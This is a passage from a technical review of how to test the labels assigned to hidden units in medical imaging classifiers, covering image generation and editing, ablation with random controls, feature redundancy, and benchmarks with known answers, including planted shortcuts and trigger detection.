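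Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, used this kind of score to search for a unit's label. In each round, a language model receives a list of concepts with their scores and proposes a new one. A generator draws five pictures of the new concept, and its score is the unit's mean activation on them. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and the highest-scoring concept overall becomes the label. One unit started with "pool table" at 0.88 and "dumbbell" at 0.72. In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46.

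LINE's labels reached an average AUC of 0.95 on the CoSy benchmark, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. But LINE's search and the benchmark used the same image generator, and LINE's scores fell when its search used a different one, though they stayed above those of the other methods. Zaigrajew and colleagues also correlated activations on real photographs with a vision-language model's estimate of how well the label fits. LINE again scored highest, but its average correlation was only 0.047. A label can evidently produce pictures that activate a unit and still predict very little about the unit's activity on ordinary images. Scores like CoSy's also favour labels that are too narrow, since they don't measure what else activates the unit.

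For the drain unit, the result would depend on how often the generator draws a drain for each label. Suppose a generator of chest X-rays was trained on films like those in the second hospital and draws a drain in 80% of its pneumothorax pictures. The unit is fully active on those pictures and inactive on the rest, so the false label "pneumothorax" gets a DMA of 0.80 and an AUC of about 0.90. Suppose also that the generator draws thin tubes poorly, and only half of its "chest drain" pictures contain one that activates the unit. The true label "chest drain" then scores lower than the false one, with a DMA of 0.50 and an AUC of about 0.75.

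### Removing one object from a scene

Editing a real image keeps the background, so the generator doesn't have to create a whole scene. Zaigrajew and colleagues took real photographs that strongly activated a unit and used an image editor to remove the object named in LINE's label. When they removed a volcano from a landscape, the activation of the "volcano" unit fell almost to zero. The same happened with a steam train, and removing or altering a barometer lowered the activation of a third unit.

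These examples don't give a success rate, and the researchers describe several ways the edits went wrong. Sometimes the object remained, or the editor changed something unrelated. The edited picture could also have a different resolution from the original, which seemed to lower activations by itself. This last problem is the most worrying because it makes any label look right. A simple control would be to have the editor remove another object of similar size from the same photograph. If the activation falls just as far, the fall is not evidence for the label.

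### Medical edits

*CoSy* and *LINE* used everyday images, for which good generators exist. *CoSy* names healthcare as a next step, but Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that medicine may lack good enough generators. The melanoma study could not use DMA because no suitable generator was available.

This work is more advanced for chest X-rays. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) removed the pneumothorax and kept the drain, which is the edit needed to test the drain unit. They found existing editing methods unsuitable because the generator had learned from X-rays in which the two occur together, so an instruction to remove the disease could also remove the drain. After such an edit, the drain unit would stop responding, and the label "pneumothorax" would seem to have passed a causal test.

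Their solution uses two masks drawn on the film and a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps). The text instruction applies only inside the "edit" mask, which covers the collapsed lung. After every step, the method restores the original content inside the "keep" mask, which covers the drain. The rest of the film may change slightly so that no seams appear. When Pérez-García and colleagues gave the edited films to a pneumothorax classifier, it still classified them as pneumothorax because it was detecting the drains. They tested only the classifier's output, but the same films could show whether a hidden unit stays active.

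The method relies on the two things mostly occupying different places. That isn't quite true of a drain, whose tip usually lies in the space where the air collects, so a radiologist would have to check the edits near the tip. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) similarly warns that newer editors can make the requested change and still alter another finding or move a support device.

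Other tools, such as *RoentMod* (2025), insert a chosen finding into a real chest X-ray. Its results suggest that classifiers trained on multiple findings may use one finding as a proxy for another. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) notes that edits can reveal such shortcuts even when every available test X-ray has the same bias as the training data. It also acknowledges that its method relies on strong causal assumptions that real data probably violate.

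Edited images must be more than realistic to test this unit. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025), eye specialists could hardly tell generated images from real ones. But a film from which both the drain and the collapsed lung have been removed may look realistic and still be useless for this test.

### Letting clinicians describe the change

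All these edits require someone to choose the concept first. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, instead edited the images first and identified the concepts afterwards. For each of five skin cancer classifiers, they trained generators to turn an image into two versions, one that the classifier scored as more benign and one as more malignant. Two dermatologists, working independently and blind, then noted how the versions differed. Over thousands of images, the most frequent difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also look for. Other differences were harder to justify, such as the texture of the surrounding skin or a pink tint across the whole image.

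The same procedure could work for a hidden unit if the generator learned to raise and lower the unit's activation instead of the classifier's score. For the drain unit, clinicians should see tubes appear and disappear. Collapsed lungs might appear and disappear with them, since generators tend to change several features at once. DeGrave and colleagues reduced this problem by training their generators to change only what affected the classifier, but they still could not separate darker skin from darker lighting.

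They also checked one finding directly by shifting the colours of 20,260 images, which needs no generator, and recording the scores. One classifier scored pinker images as more benign and another scored them as more malignant, consistent with the dermatologists' notes. They knew of no reliable way to change most other attributes, such as an irregular pigment network, without also changing others.

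Researchers should use simple edits like this more often. Dreyer and colleagues pasted rulers and plasters from real skin images onto clean ones, and gave other images a red hue, to measure how much a melanoma network's accuracy fell. Their network had units labelled as responding to a scale bar, a blue plaster and red skin, so recording how those units responded to the same images would have tested the labels directly. Researchers can also alter the skin before taking the photograph. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a study that compared a skin cancer system's output before and after someone applied surgical ink to the patient's skin.

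### Edits that would expose the drain unit

The useful edits are those for which "pneumothorax" and "chest drain" predict different results.

| Starting film | Edit | Prediction of "pneumothorax" | Drain unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung with drain | Remove the drain | Stays active | Goes quiet |
| Collapsed lung with drain | Re-expand the lung | Goes quiet | Stays active |
| Collapsed lung with drain | Remove both | Goes quiet | Goes quiet |
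| Normal lungs, no drain | Add a collapsed lung | Becomes active | Stays quiet |
| Normal lungs, no drain | Add a drain | Stays quiet | Becomes active |

The third edit can't distinguish the two labels, and a careless editor makes it by accident. The first two are also safer than the last because they produce films like those hospitals really have, from untreated patients and from patients whose lung has re-expanded around a drain. A drain in an otherwise healthy chest is rare, and a network may respond oddly to images unlike any in its training data.

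The best test uses four versions of each film: one with neither the drain nor the collapsed lung, one with each alone, and one with both. Some units may respond only when both are present. Removing either one would then stop the response, so a researcher who tried only one of these edits would attribute the response to whichever one they had removed.

A radiologist who doesn't know the activations should mark the findings and devices on every version of each image, because the edits may not match the instructions given to the editor. Researchers should use only these marks to decide which failed edits to discard. DeGrave and colleagues discarded images that had not changed the classifier's score as intended, which made sense for finding out what affects the score. In a test of a label, however, discarding edits that failed to change the activation would remove the evidence against the label.

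## Does removing the unit change the diagnosis as the label predicts?

Editing an image shows what a unit responds to. To test whether the network uses the unit, researchers ablate it by setting its activation to a fixed value while keeping the image unchanged. They then run the rest of the network and measure how the output changes. Ablating a unit labelled "pneumothorax" should lower the pneumothorax score on films that activate the unit, and change scores for unrelated findings much less.

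### How an ablation works

Before removing any units, researchers choose which ones to test and write down what each label predicts, including which output should change and in which direction. If they instead try every unit and keep those with the largest effects, they need to measure those effects again on new images, because some will have been large by chance.

Next they choose the replacement value, usually zero. An alternative is the unit's mean over many images, which removes the differences between images but keeps the unit's average contribution. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two in networks for small photographs and found that the mean did more damage, probably because many units are at zero for most images and rarely take their mean value. The choice hardly matters for the drain unit if its activation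 is 1 on the 100 films with drains and 0 on the other 9,900, because its mean is then only 0.01. It matters much more for a unit that is active on nearly every image.

A third option, activation patching, is to copy the unit's activation from another image. The unit then takes a value that it has on some image, and researchers can choose a second image that differs from the first in only one respect. Zafeiriou and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Patra and colleagues that combined activation patching with sparse autoencoders to look for the mechanisms that make pathology networks vulnerable to adversarial images, which are altered to mislead the networks.

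The researchers then rerun the network on the same images. Everything before the unit stays the same, and the later layers compute their outputs from the replacement value. Ablating the unit to zero removes only activity that was already there, whereas steering MAIRA-2 added activity at every position.

Finally, they compare the change in the named diagnosis with the change in other diagnoses, since a removal that lowers every score equally has probably just damaged the network. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* makes this comparison for everyday images. Zeroing face-selective units and zeroing scene-selective units impaired recognition in different, predictable ways. They also remove random units for comparison. These should be similar to the chosen units in number and in how often and how strongly they are active. Otherwise the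 chosen units may have a larger effect only because removing them takes away more of the network's activity.

### Early results on single units

In 2018, researchers disagreed about whether units with a clear preference matter to a network at all. Morcos and colleagues measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

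Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its mean activation on all the others. The selectivity index is 0 for a unit with no preference and 1 for a unit that is active on a single class. The researchers then removed units one at a time. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.095). In a network for small photographs, the correlation was negative (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units might be a misleading way to understand a network.

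Selectivity for a class is also weak evidence for a label. The drain unit's mean activation is 0.3 on films with a pneumothorax and about 0.001 on the rest, so its selectivity for pneumothorax is 0.99.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found that removing a unit can sharply reduce accuracy on some classes while barely changing overall accuracy. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places. When they removed a unit that responded to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls reduced accuracy by 50% for waterfalls, and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit reduced accuracy by over 10%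 in at least one class. Such losses have little effect on overall accuracy because each class makes up only 1/365 of it. Removing more selective units tended to cause a larger drop in the worst-affected class, so selectivity did predict importance by this measure.

Zhou and colleagues also removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy for that class by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random units made almost no difference. This comparison somewhat favours the chosen units, because they were selected for their effect on accuracy, and that effect was apparently measured on the same images. Several of the same researchers returned to the subject in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020).

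In medical classifiers, the effect of removing a unit also needs to be measured separately for each diagnosis. In the hospital from the earlier examples, only 3% of films show a pneumothorax, so removing a unit could ruin pneumothorax detection while barely changing overall accuracy.

### A controlled removal in prostate cancer grading

In November 2026, Zafeiriou and colleagues published an ablation study, with random controls, of a system that grades prostate cancer. Pathologists grade this cancer by the shapes its glands form. They assign each area of tumour a Gleason pattern of 3, 4 or 5, where 5 is the most aggressive. The patterns in a biopsy determine the patient's grade.

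In this system, a large pathology network turns each patch of tissue, about 32 micrometres wide, into 1,536 numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites these as 2,048 features, of which about 48 are active on an average patch. The researchers first trained the autoencoder on 4,048 biopsy slides without giving it the names of any structures.

They then trained the autoencoder further to name some of its features. Three pathologists had outlined nine kinds of structure on each of the 812 small tissue cores used for this training. The features had to predict what share of the three pathologists had marked each structure on each patch, and a penalty limited how many features could be used to predict each one. Features still used for a structure at the end of training were named after it. Three structures were too rare to model reliably, which left 69 named features for the other six.

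| Pattern | Structures | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Well-formed glands | 16 |
| 4 | Cribriform glands; poorly formed and fused glands | 34 |
| 5 | Cords; solid groups; comedonecrosis (dead tissue within the tumour) | 20 |

The numbers add up to 70 because some features have more than one name.

A separate grading network takes all 2,048 features as input and predicts which patterns are present on each patch. On scans from one of three scanners, it agreed with three pathologists about as well as they agreed with each other. Its weighted kappa with them was between 0.75 and 0.80, and their kappas with each other were between 0.75 and 0.84. This agreement suggests that the network used in the ablation might be worth explaining.

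For each pattern, the researchers set its named features to zero, ran the grading network again and counted how many patches it still assigned to the pattern (each assignment is a "call"). As a control, they did the same with 20 random sets of unnamed features, each matched to the named set in size and activation frequency. They ran this control on 100 of the 506 test slides.

| Pattern | Named features removed, 506 slides | Named features removed, 100 slides | Random sets removed, 100 slides |
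|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

Removing the features for well-formed glands also increased pattern 4 calls by 52% and pattern 5 calls by 19%. Zafeiriou and colleagues suggest that the network assigns tissue to a higher pattern when the evidence for pattern 3 is missing. General damage to the network is a less likely explanation, since it would probably lower the calls for all three patterns. A table showing the effect of every removal on every pattern would strengthen this argument.

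### How much the prostate result proves

For each pattern, the named set had a larger effect than any of the 20 random sets. If the named set were no different from a random one, it would rank first of the 21 with probability 1/21, or about 0.048. That is the lowest p-value this design can give, however large the effect. It is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but correcting for three patterns lowers the threshold to 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The researchers would have needed at least 59 random sets per pattern to reach that.

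This is a minor weakness, because a rank does not reflect the size of the gap. Removing the named set cut pattern 3 calls by 97.8%, while removing any of the random sets cut them by at most 9.5%. More random sets of the same kind would almost certainly give a lower p-value. Whether these random sets were the right kind is a more important question.

The random sets matched the named ones in size and frequency but not in strength. On patches that the grading network assigned to patterns 3, 4 and 5, the 69 named features, only 3.4% of all features, made up a median of 37%, 39% and 41% of its input, weighted by how strongly each feature connects to its first layer. Zeroing a named set may therefore remove much more of the input than zeroing a random set, and removing enough input could change the network's calls whatever the features represent.

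Where features are active also matters. In the test slides, the named features carry 42% of the activation on tumour patches but 12% on other tissue. If the researchers matched frequency over all tissue, some random sets may have been active mostly outside the tumour, where removing them could hardly affect a pattern 4 call. A stricter control would remove unnamed features that are as frequent and as strong as the named ones on the patches where the network finds pattern 4.

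Strength is unlikely to explain the whole result. The pattern 4 set has about twice as many features as the pattern 3 set, yet removing it had about half the effect. Removing the pattern 3 features also increased pattern 4 calls, which looks more like a loss of specific evidence. But only a control matched for strength could show how much of the fall is specific.

About half of the pattern 4 calls stayed the same when all 34 named features were removed. Zafeiriou and colleagues explain that pattern 4 is the broadest of the three patterns and that one of its structures, glomeruloid glands, has no named features. Some of the network's evidence for pattern 4 must therefore be in unnamed features. This limits the names' value as an explanation, though it does not make them wrong. A pathologist looking at the system's map of cribriform glands may be seeing evidence that the network did not need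 for its pattern 4 call.

The names in this study also differ in kind from those that CLIP-Dissect or MAMMI assigns, because training shaped the named features to follow the pathologists' outlines. The structures in those outlines partly define the Gleason patterns, so we would expect a good grading network to use such features. The result shows that it does, but an automatic method that labels the features of a finished network could still choose wrong names. Researchers could test this by applying such a method to the original autoencoder, before the training with outlines, and repeating the removals with its labels.

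### Zeroing concept scores

Concept bottleneck models are networks that first score an image for a list of named concepts, then compute the diagnosis from those scores. Researchers often test them by setting the scores to zero. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a model that uses 45 concepts to grade the severity of placenta accreta spectrum from ultrasound images. Placenta accreta spectrum is a dangerous condition in which the placenta attaches too deeply to the womb.

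They assessed faithfulness by setting every concept score above a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 0.1, the AUC for severity fell from 86.7% to 70.2% and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 56.4%. With a threshold of 0.8, which removes only the most confident scores, the AUC was 84.1%. They conclude that the classifier relies strongly on the predicted concepts.

Wang, Hou and Chen (2024), in *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis*, ran the same test on two datasets of skin images, one of breast ultrasound images and one of lung nodule CT scans. At the lowest thresholds, the AUC fell to as low as 50%, which is no better than guessing. They say this affirms the faithfulness of the explanations.

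Such a fall is nearly inevitable, even if the concepts have no meaning. The model computes its diagnosis from the concept scores, so deleting most of them deletes most of its information about the patient. When only scores close to zero remain, they differ little between patients and the AUC approaches 50%.

The test also doesn't depend on the names. If someone swapped the names of two concepts, so that the score for "irregular shape" became the score for "calcifications" and vice versa, the same scores would exceed the threshold and be replaced with zeros, and the AUC would fall by the same amount. Because the result would be the same whether the names were right or wrong, it can't be evidence that they are right.

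A control would show whether the fall is at least specific. The researchers could delete equally strong scores for concepts that should not matter to the diagnosis, or compare the effect of one concept on several diagnoses. Neither study reports such a matched control. Yang and colleagues come closer with one example, in which correcting the score for "skin thickening" changed a prediction from benign to malignant. This tests a prediction that follows from the concept's name and could have failed, but a single chosen case doesn't show how often such predictions hold.

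After Yang and colleagues' intervention, the model still had an AUC of 70.2%, much better than guessing. Part of the reason may be the design the model builds on. For each concept, the network computes two lists of numbers from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and the concept's score sets the mixture of the two. If the intervention changed only the mixture, a concept with a score of zero could still pass on information about the image through its "absent" list. The diagnosis would then depend on more than the concept scores that a clinician sees.

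### Removals in mammography and across scanners

In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the last image layer of Mammo-CLIP. For each of two findings, masses and suspicious calcifications, Nakka ranked the features by mean activation on images with the finding and again on images without it, then took the top features from both lists. Keeping about ten of these top features and zeroing all other features often restored nearly the original AUC. Zeroing more than ten of the top features and keeping the rest made the AUC fall sharply.

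Nakka concludes that the model relies on a small set of features aligned with the concept. The small number is plausible, since a few features evidently carry most of the information. But the ranking favours features that are strongly active on everything. One of the top features for calcification, number 15699, responds to the background and stays active whether or not calcification is present. Removing a layer's strongest features will usually do more damage than removing typical ones. The main results include no comparison with other features of equal strength, so they can't show that the link with the concept matters.

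Removing features as a group also hides which of them caused the fall. Nakka checked whether the top ten features for masses were active in the areas radiologists had marked. For the version of Mammo-CLIP with extra training, the localisation score was around 0.3 for the first four features and zero for three of the others. Nakka suspects the model partly relies on confounding features such as the background. This may be true, but testing it requires removing those features separately. Removing a background feature that adds the same amount to every image's score would not change the AUC, because the images would keep the same ranking.

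In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) removed features that they wanted a pathology classifier to ignore. The classifier predicts from tissue images whether prostate cancer will return within five years. Their sparse autoencoder has 3,840 features, some of which depend more on the scanner than on the patient. To find these, they trained another classifier to distinguish two sets of scans and took the features with the largest positive weights. They set those features to zero before training the relapse classifier.

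| Features removed | AUC, two familiar types of scan | AUC, four unfamiliar types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 | 0.692 | 0.622 |

Removing most of the features improved results on unfamiliar scans slightly but unevenly, as expected if the removed features mainly carry information about the scanner. For thinly cut tissue, the AUC after removing 3,500 features was 0.586, below the 0.605 of a classifier that used the pathology network's own output without an autoencoder. Witte and colleagues compared their choice of features with random ones for a separate index of robustness, but not for these AUCs. Keeping any 340 of the 3,840 features might therefore help a classifier generalise, whether or not the rest carry information about the scanner.

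Because the classifier was trained after the features were removed, it could learn to use other features instead. The result shows that a classifier can predict relapse without the removed features, but not whether one trained on all 3,840 would use them. To test a claim about use, researchers have to remove the features from a trained classifier without retraining it.

### Backup units can hide a real role

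Even in a finished network, removing a unit may have no effect because another unit does the same job. Suppose a classifier has two drain units, each with an activation of 1 when a drain is present, and the next layer adds the two but caps the result at 1. Removing either unit leaves the result at 1, so the pneumothorax score doesn't change. A researcher who removes one unit at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. Removing both lowers the result to 0 and changes the score, which shows that the network does use them.

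Training can encourage such backups. Many developers use dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't depend too much on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network with enough capacity can become robust to dropout by copying the same information into several units. It would then withstand the removal of units until all the copies were gone.

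Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024), in *From explanation to intervention*, found extensive redundancy of this kind in a network that distinguishes chest X-rays showing pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, from healthy ones. Randomly switching off up to 70% of the channels in its last convolutional layer did not affect its performance. The researchers could label 19% of the channels by the part of the chest where they were most active, such as the outline of the heart, and called the rest uninterpretable.

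| Channels left on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 96.2% |
| Labelled channels only (19%) | 94.3% |
| Uninterpretable channels only (81%) | 93.0% |

Switching off every labelled channel lowers performance by only 3.2 percentage points, yet the network also does almost as well as normal when only the labelled channels are left on. The labelled and unlabelled channels each contain most of the information needed, so a small drop after removing one group doesn't show that the group is unimportant. The task was easy, with two classes and 400 training images, and a network for many diseases may have less redundancy.

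The small fall after one removal is therefore weak evidence against the claim that the model uses that unit. Researchers can also switch off everything except the chosen units, as Ngan and colleagues did, to test what those units can support. This test also needs a control. When they kept the same numbers of random uninterpretable channels instead of the labelled ones, accuracy levelled off at about 78%, so the labelled channels were evidently more informative than most.

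Another method is to remove suspected backup units together and check whether the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. A layer of 1,024 units has 523,776 pairs, so it makes sense to start with units whose activations are strongly correlated. Recording activations in later layers would also help, because a later unit may compensate for the removal by becoming more active.

### A wrong label can pass

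Ablation can also support a false label. Removing the drain unit lowers the pneumothorax score, just as its wrong label predicts. Removing matched random units will have little effect, and removing the drain unit will hardly change most other diagnoses, so the wrong label would pass all the usual checks.

In the Gleason study, removing the five features named "comedonecrosis" cuts pattern 5 calls by 65%, but the name may be wrong. On cores that the researchers had kept out of training, only one of the five was more closely associated with comedonecrosis than with any other structure. The set also shares most of its features with the set for cords. Since both structures belong to pattern 5, a fall in pattern 5 calls can't show which of the two names is right.

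To distinguish two labels, researchers need images on which the labels predict different effects. For the drain unit, this means separating films by whether they show a drain. Let ℓ(*x*) be the classifier's log-odds of pneumothorax for film *x*, and ℓ₀(*x*) the log-odds after setting the unit to zero. If *p* is the probability that the classifier gives, the log-odds are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The effect of the unit on that film is

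$$\Delta(x) = \ell(x) - \ell_0(x)$$

Suppose the drain unit adds 2 to the log-odds whenever it is active. Among the hospital's 10,000 films, it is active on 90 of the 300 with a pneumothorax and on 10 of the 9,700 without. Its average effect is 90 × 2/300 = 0.6 on films with a pneumothorax and 10 × 2/9,700 ≈ 0.002 on films without. The effect is almost 300 times as large on pneumothorax films, which would seem to strongly support the label "pneumothorax" even though the unit responds to drains. Splitting each group by whether a drain is present gives a different result.

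| Films | Number | "Pneumothorax" predicts | "Chest drain" predicts | Effect of the drain unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung and drain | 90 | Score falls | Score falls | 2 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 210 | Score falls | No change | 0 |
| Drain, no collapsed lung | 10 | No change | Score falls | 2 |
| Neither | 9,690 | No change | No change | 0 |

The two middle rows distinguish between the labels, and both support "chest drain". They can also reveal other kinds of unit. Removing a unit that responds only when a drain and a collapsed lung are both present would have no effect in either row, while removing one that responds to either of them would have an effect in both.

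Log-odds matter here because the two groups of pneumothorax films start from different scores. The same fall of 2 in the log-odds takes a probability of 0.98 to 0.87, but 0.50 to 0.12. Counting correct diagnoses can be worse than comparing probabilities. A classifier that misses most untreated pneumothoraces has few correct diagnoses to lose in that group, so removing even a true pneumothorax unit would seem to have little effect there.

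Untreated patients also tend to have a smaller pneumothorax, because doctors are more likely to drain a large one. A unit that really responds to collapsed lungs might therefore be less active on their films. Researchers should compare films of treated and untreated patients with a similar amount of air around the lung, as measured by a radiologist who doesn't know the results.

If removing the unit has no effect on untreated films, the unit may be inactive on them, like the drain unit, or it may be active while another part of the model compensates for its removal. Its activations on those films will show which explanation is right. Setting a unit to zero can't have any effect where it is already zero, so the decisive rows partly repeat the activation test. Ablation also measures how much the unit contributes to the diagnosis on each group of films.

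Activation patching is another version of the test. For a film showing a collapsed lung and a drain, the researcher replaces the unit's activation with its value from an untreated patient whose lung has collapsed to a similar degree. Both films show a pneumothorax, so the label "pneumothorax" predicts little change. But the log-odds fall by 2 for the drain unit. Copying the value in the other direction raises the untreated patient's log-odds by 2, although that patient's lung is unchanged.

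The scores for other diagnoses can also help test the label. Doctors use chest drains to treat pleural effusion too, so a classifier may have learned to use a drain as evidence of effusion. If removing the unit lowers the effusion score on films with drains, "chest drain" explains the effects on both the pneumothorax and effusion scores, while "pneumothorax" explains only the first.

Finding enough films may be the hardest part. The hospital has only ten that show a drain without a collapsed lung, so a few unusual patients could dominate the average. Follow-up films taken after the lung has re-expanded would add more. Kina and Petersen's test set contains only the two kinds of film needed to decide between the labels.

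## Do the tests work where the right label is known?

We know the right label for the drain unit because the unit is invented. Real hidden units don't come with a known label, but researchers can still try a labelling method, or a test of labels, on units or networks where they know the right answer. A failure there is informative by itself, but after a success they still need a reason to think that ordinary hidden units are similar enough for the result to carry over.

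### Output units

Every classifier has named output units, so these are the easiest units to find with known labels. CLIP-Dissect named up to 95.0% of them correctly on everyday photographs, and Oikarinen and colleagues relied mostly on such units to rank their scores.

However, an output unit may not have learned the finding it is named after. A peer reviewer raised this concern about MAMMI, but it applies to all such tests. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), a network learned to score chest X-rays for 11 concepts. Its average AUC was 0.80, and it did worse on rare concepts such as consolidation than on common ones. Wrong annotations may explain some of the errors, but the outputs probably also respond to things other than the concepts they are named after.

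This can make the test misleading in medicine when a classifier has learned a shortcut. Suppose its "pneumothorax" output mostly follows chest drains. A method that labels this output "chest drain" is right, but the test would mark that label wrong and accept "pneumothorax".

### Functions built to be explained

Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the function themselves. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of over 2,000 functions on numbers, strings and words. A labelling method can run each function on inputs it selects but has no access to the code. The functions most like hidden units score how closely a word is associated with a subject, such as "plants and botany". There are 140 of these, and another 60 respond to either of two subjects, like a polysemantic unit. Other functions follow a rule with an exception, such as giving the capital of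 any country outside Asia.

The best method, an agent that used a language model to plan experiments, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Today's language models would probably do better, so the kind of error is more interesting than the rate. The descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behaviour and miss local details. Labelling the drain unit "pneumothorax" is a similar mistake, because the label fails for untreated patients.

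Even these functions don't have perfect ground truth, because a language model computes the word scores. On average, it gave 0.85 to words that people had chosen for a subject and 0.08 to words chosen for other subjects.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, did something similar with 130 image classifiers. Each combines an object detector with a second model that lowers the score, by an amount the researchers can adjust, if a chosen attribute is missing. One, for example, detects birds but gives lower scores to birds that aren't on a beach. Their agent, SAIA, proposes an attribute, generates and edits images to test it, then checks its conclusion on new images and starts again if the conclusion predicts the scores badly.

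SAIA beat methods that did not check their conclusions, but it did worse when the preference was weak or went against a stereotype. For classifiers that preferred two attributes, SAIA found both in 80% of cases when the classifier required both, but in only 20% when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. These percentages are rough because there were only five classifiers of each type, but a hidden unit that responds to either a drain or a collapsed lung could easily get an incomplete label in the same way.

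Sparse autoencoders can go wrong before anyone labels their features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four types of autoencoder could recover 3,200 known features from artificial activations. Each activation combined about 20 of the features, compressed into 100 numbers. When all the features were equally common, one type recovered 99.9% of them. Another recovered only 3, although its output explained about two thirds of the variation in the activations.

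When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, the best type recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%. They found almost only the most common features. The test features were random directions, unlike real features, so the percentages may not apply to medical networks. But a bias towards common features would be a serious problem for rare findings.

### Planted shortcuts and hidden triggers

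Researchers can get closer to real medical errors by altering the training data so that a classifier learns a shortcut they have chosen. In the Oxford thesis *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) did this with chest X-rays, using support devices such as tubes and pacemakers as the shortcut. Nicolson removed every patient who had atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) but no device from the training data, so that atelectasis always came with a device in the remaining data.

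Nicolson then tested a method called TextCAVs. It uses a vision-language model to turn a sentence *c* into a direction *v*(*c*) in the classifier's last hidden layer. If *w*(*k*) is the list of weights that connects this layer to the output for finding *k*, the sensitivity is

$$S(c,k) = w(k) \cdot v(c)$$

A high value means that moving the activations in the direction of the sentence raises the score for the finding. Nicolson ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports for each finding and looked at the top 50.

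For a classifier trained on the unaltered data, 56% of the top sentences for atelectasis were about atelectasis, compared with 4% for the classifier with the shortcut. The number of sentences about devices rose from 13 to 44 out of 50. For the other four outputs, the share of relevant sentences changed by at most 10 percentage points. The average AUC fell only from 0.83 to 0.81, so an ordinary accuracy check could easily have missed the shortcut.

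The 13 device sentences for the unaltered classifier are harder to interpret. They could be noise, or that classifier may also have learned to use devices, since its training data came from real hospitals. A developer with only one network would have nothing to compare against when deciding whether 13 out of 50 is a warning sign.

Nicolson also entered the method in a competition to find hidden triggers in a network for everyday photographs. The organisers had trained the network to give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger, such as a fork, was present. For 12 of the triggers, about 100 crowd workers saw the method's top five concepts and picked the trigger from eight options. On average, 29% were right, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. The results ranged from 8% to 74%.

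The competition organisers kept four more triggers secret, and Nicolson found all of them: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. This is impressive, but Nicolson knew which classes had a trigger and could try new words interactively. All four were also ordinary objects, which suit the method best. Nicolson thinks the method would probably have missed a secret trigger based on image style.

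Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in hand and knee X-rays. They also checked that the networks had learned the shortcut. If *x* is an image without the tag and *j* is the class that had the tag in training, their measure is

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{prediction for } x \text{ with tag} = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction for } x \neq j\big)$$

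They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if the score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and shortcut. This check matters because planted shortcuts don't always work well. In the competition, the fork produced the intended wrong answer only 30.8% of the time.

TCAV, a concept-based method, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it had trouble with the blur. When they tested only clinical concepts, the results for the shortcut networks were statistically indistinguishable from those for normal networks. A labelling method whose vocabulary lacks the word "tag" would likewise miss the tag shortcut.

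The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier that might rely on a shortcut. Only the group that had both TCAV explanations and a warning about possible shortcuts tended to reject the faulty classifier.

### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing about medicine or language. If labels for its units score as well as labels for a trained network's units, a high score can't be evidence that training produced the labelled concept.

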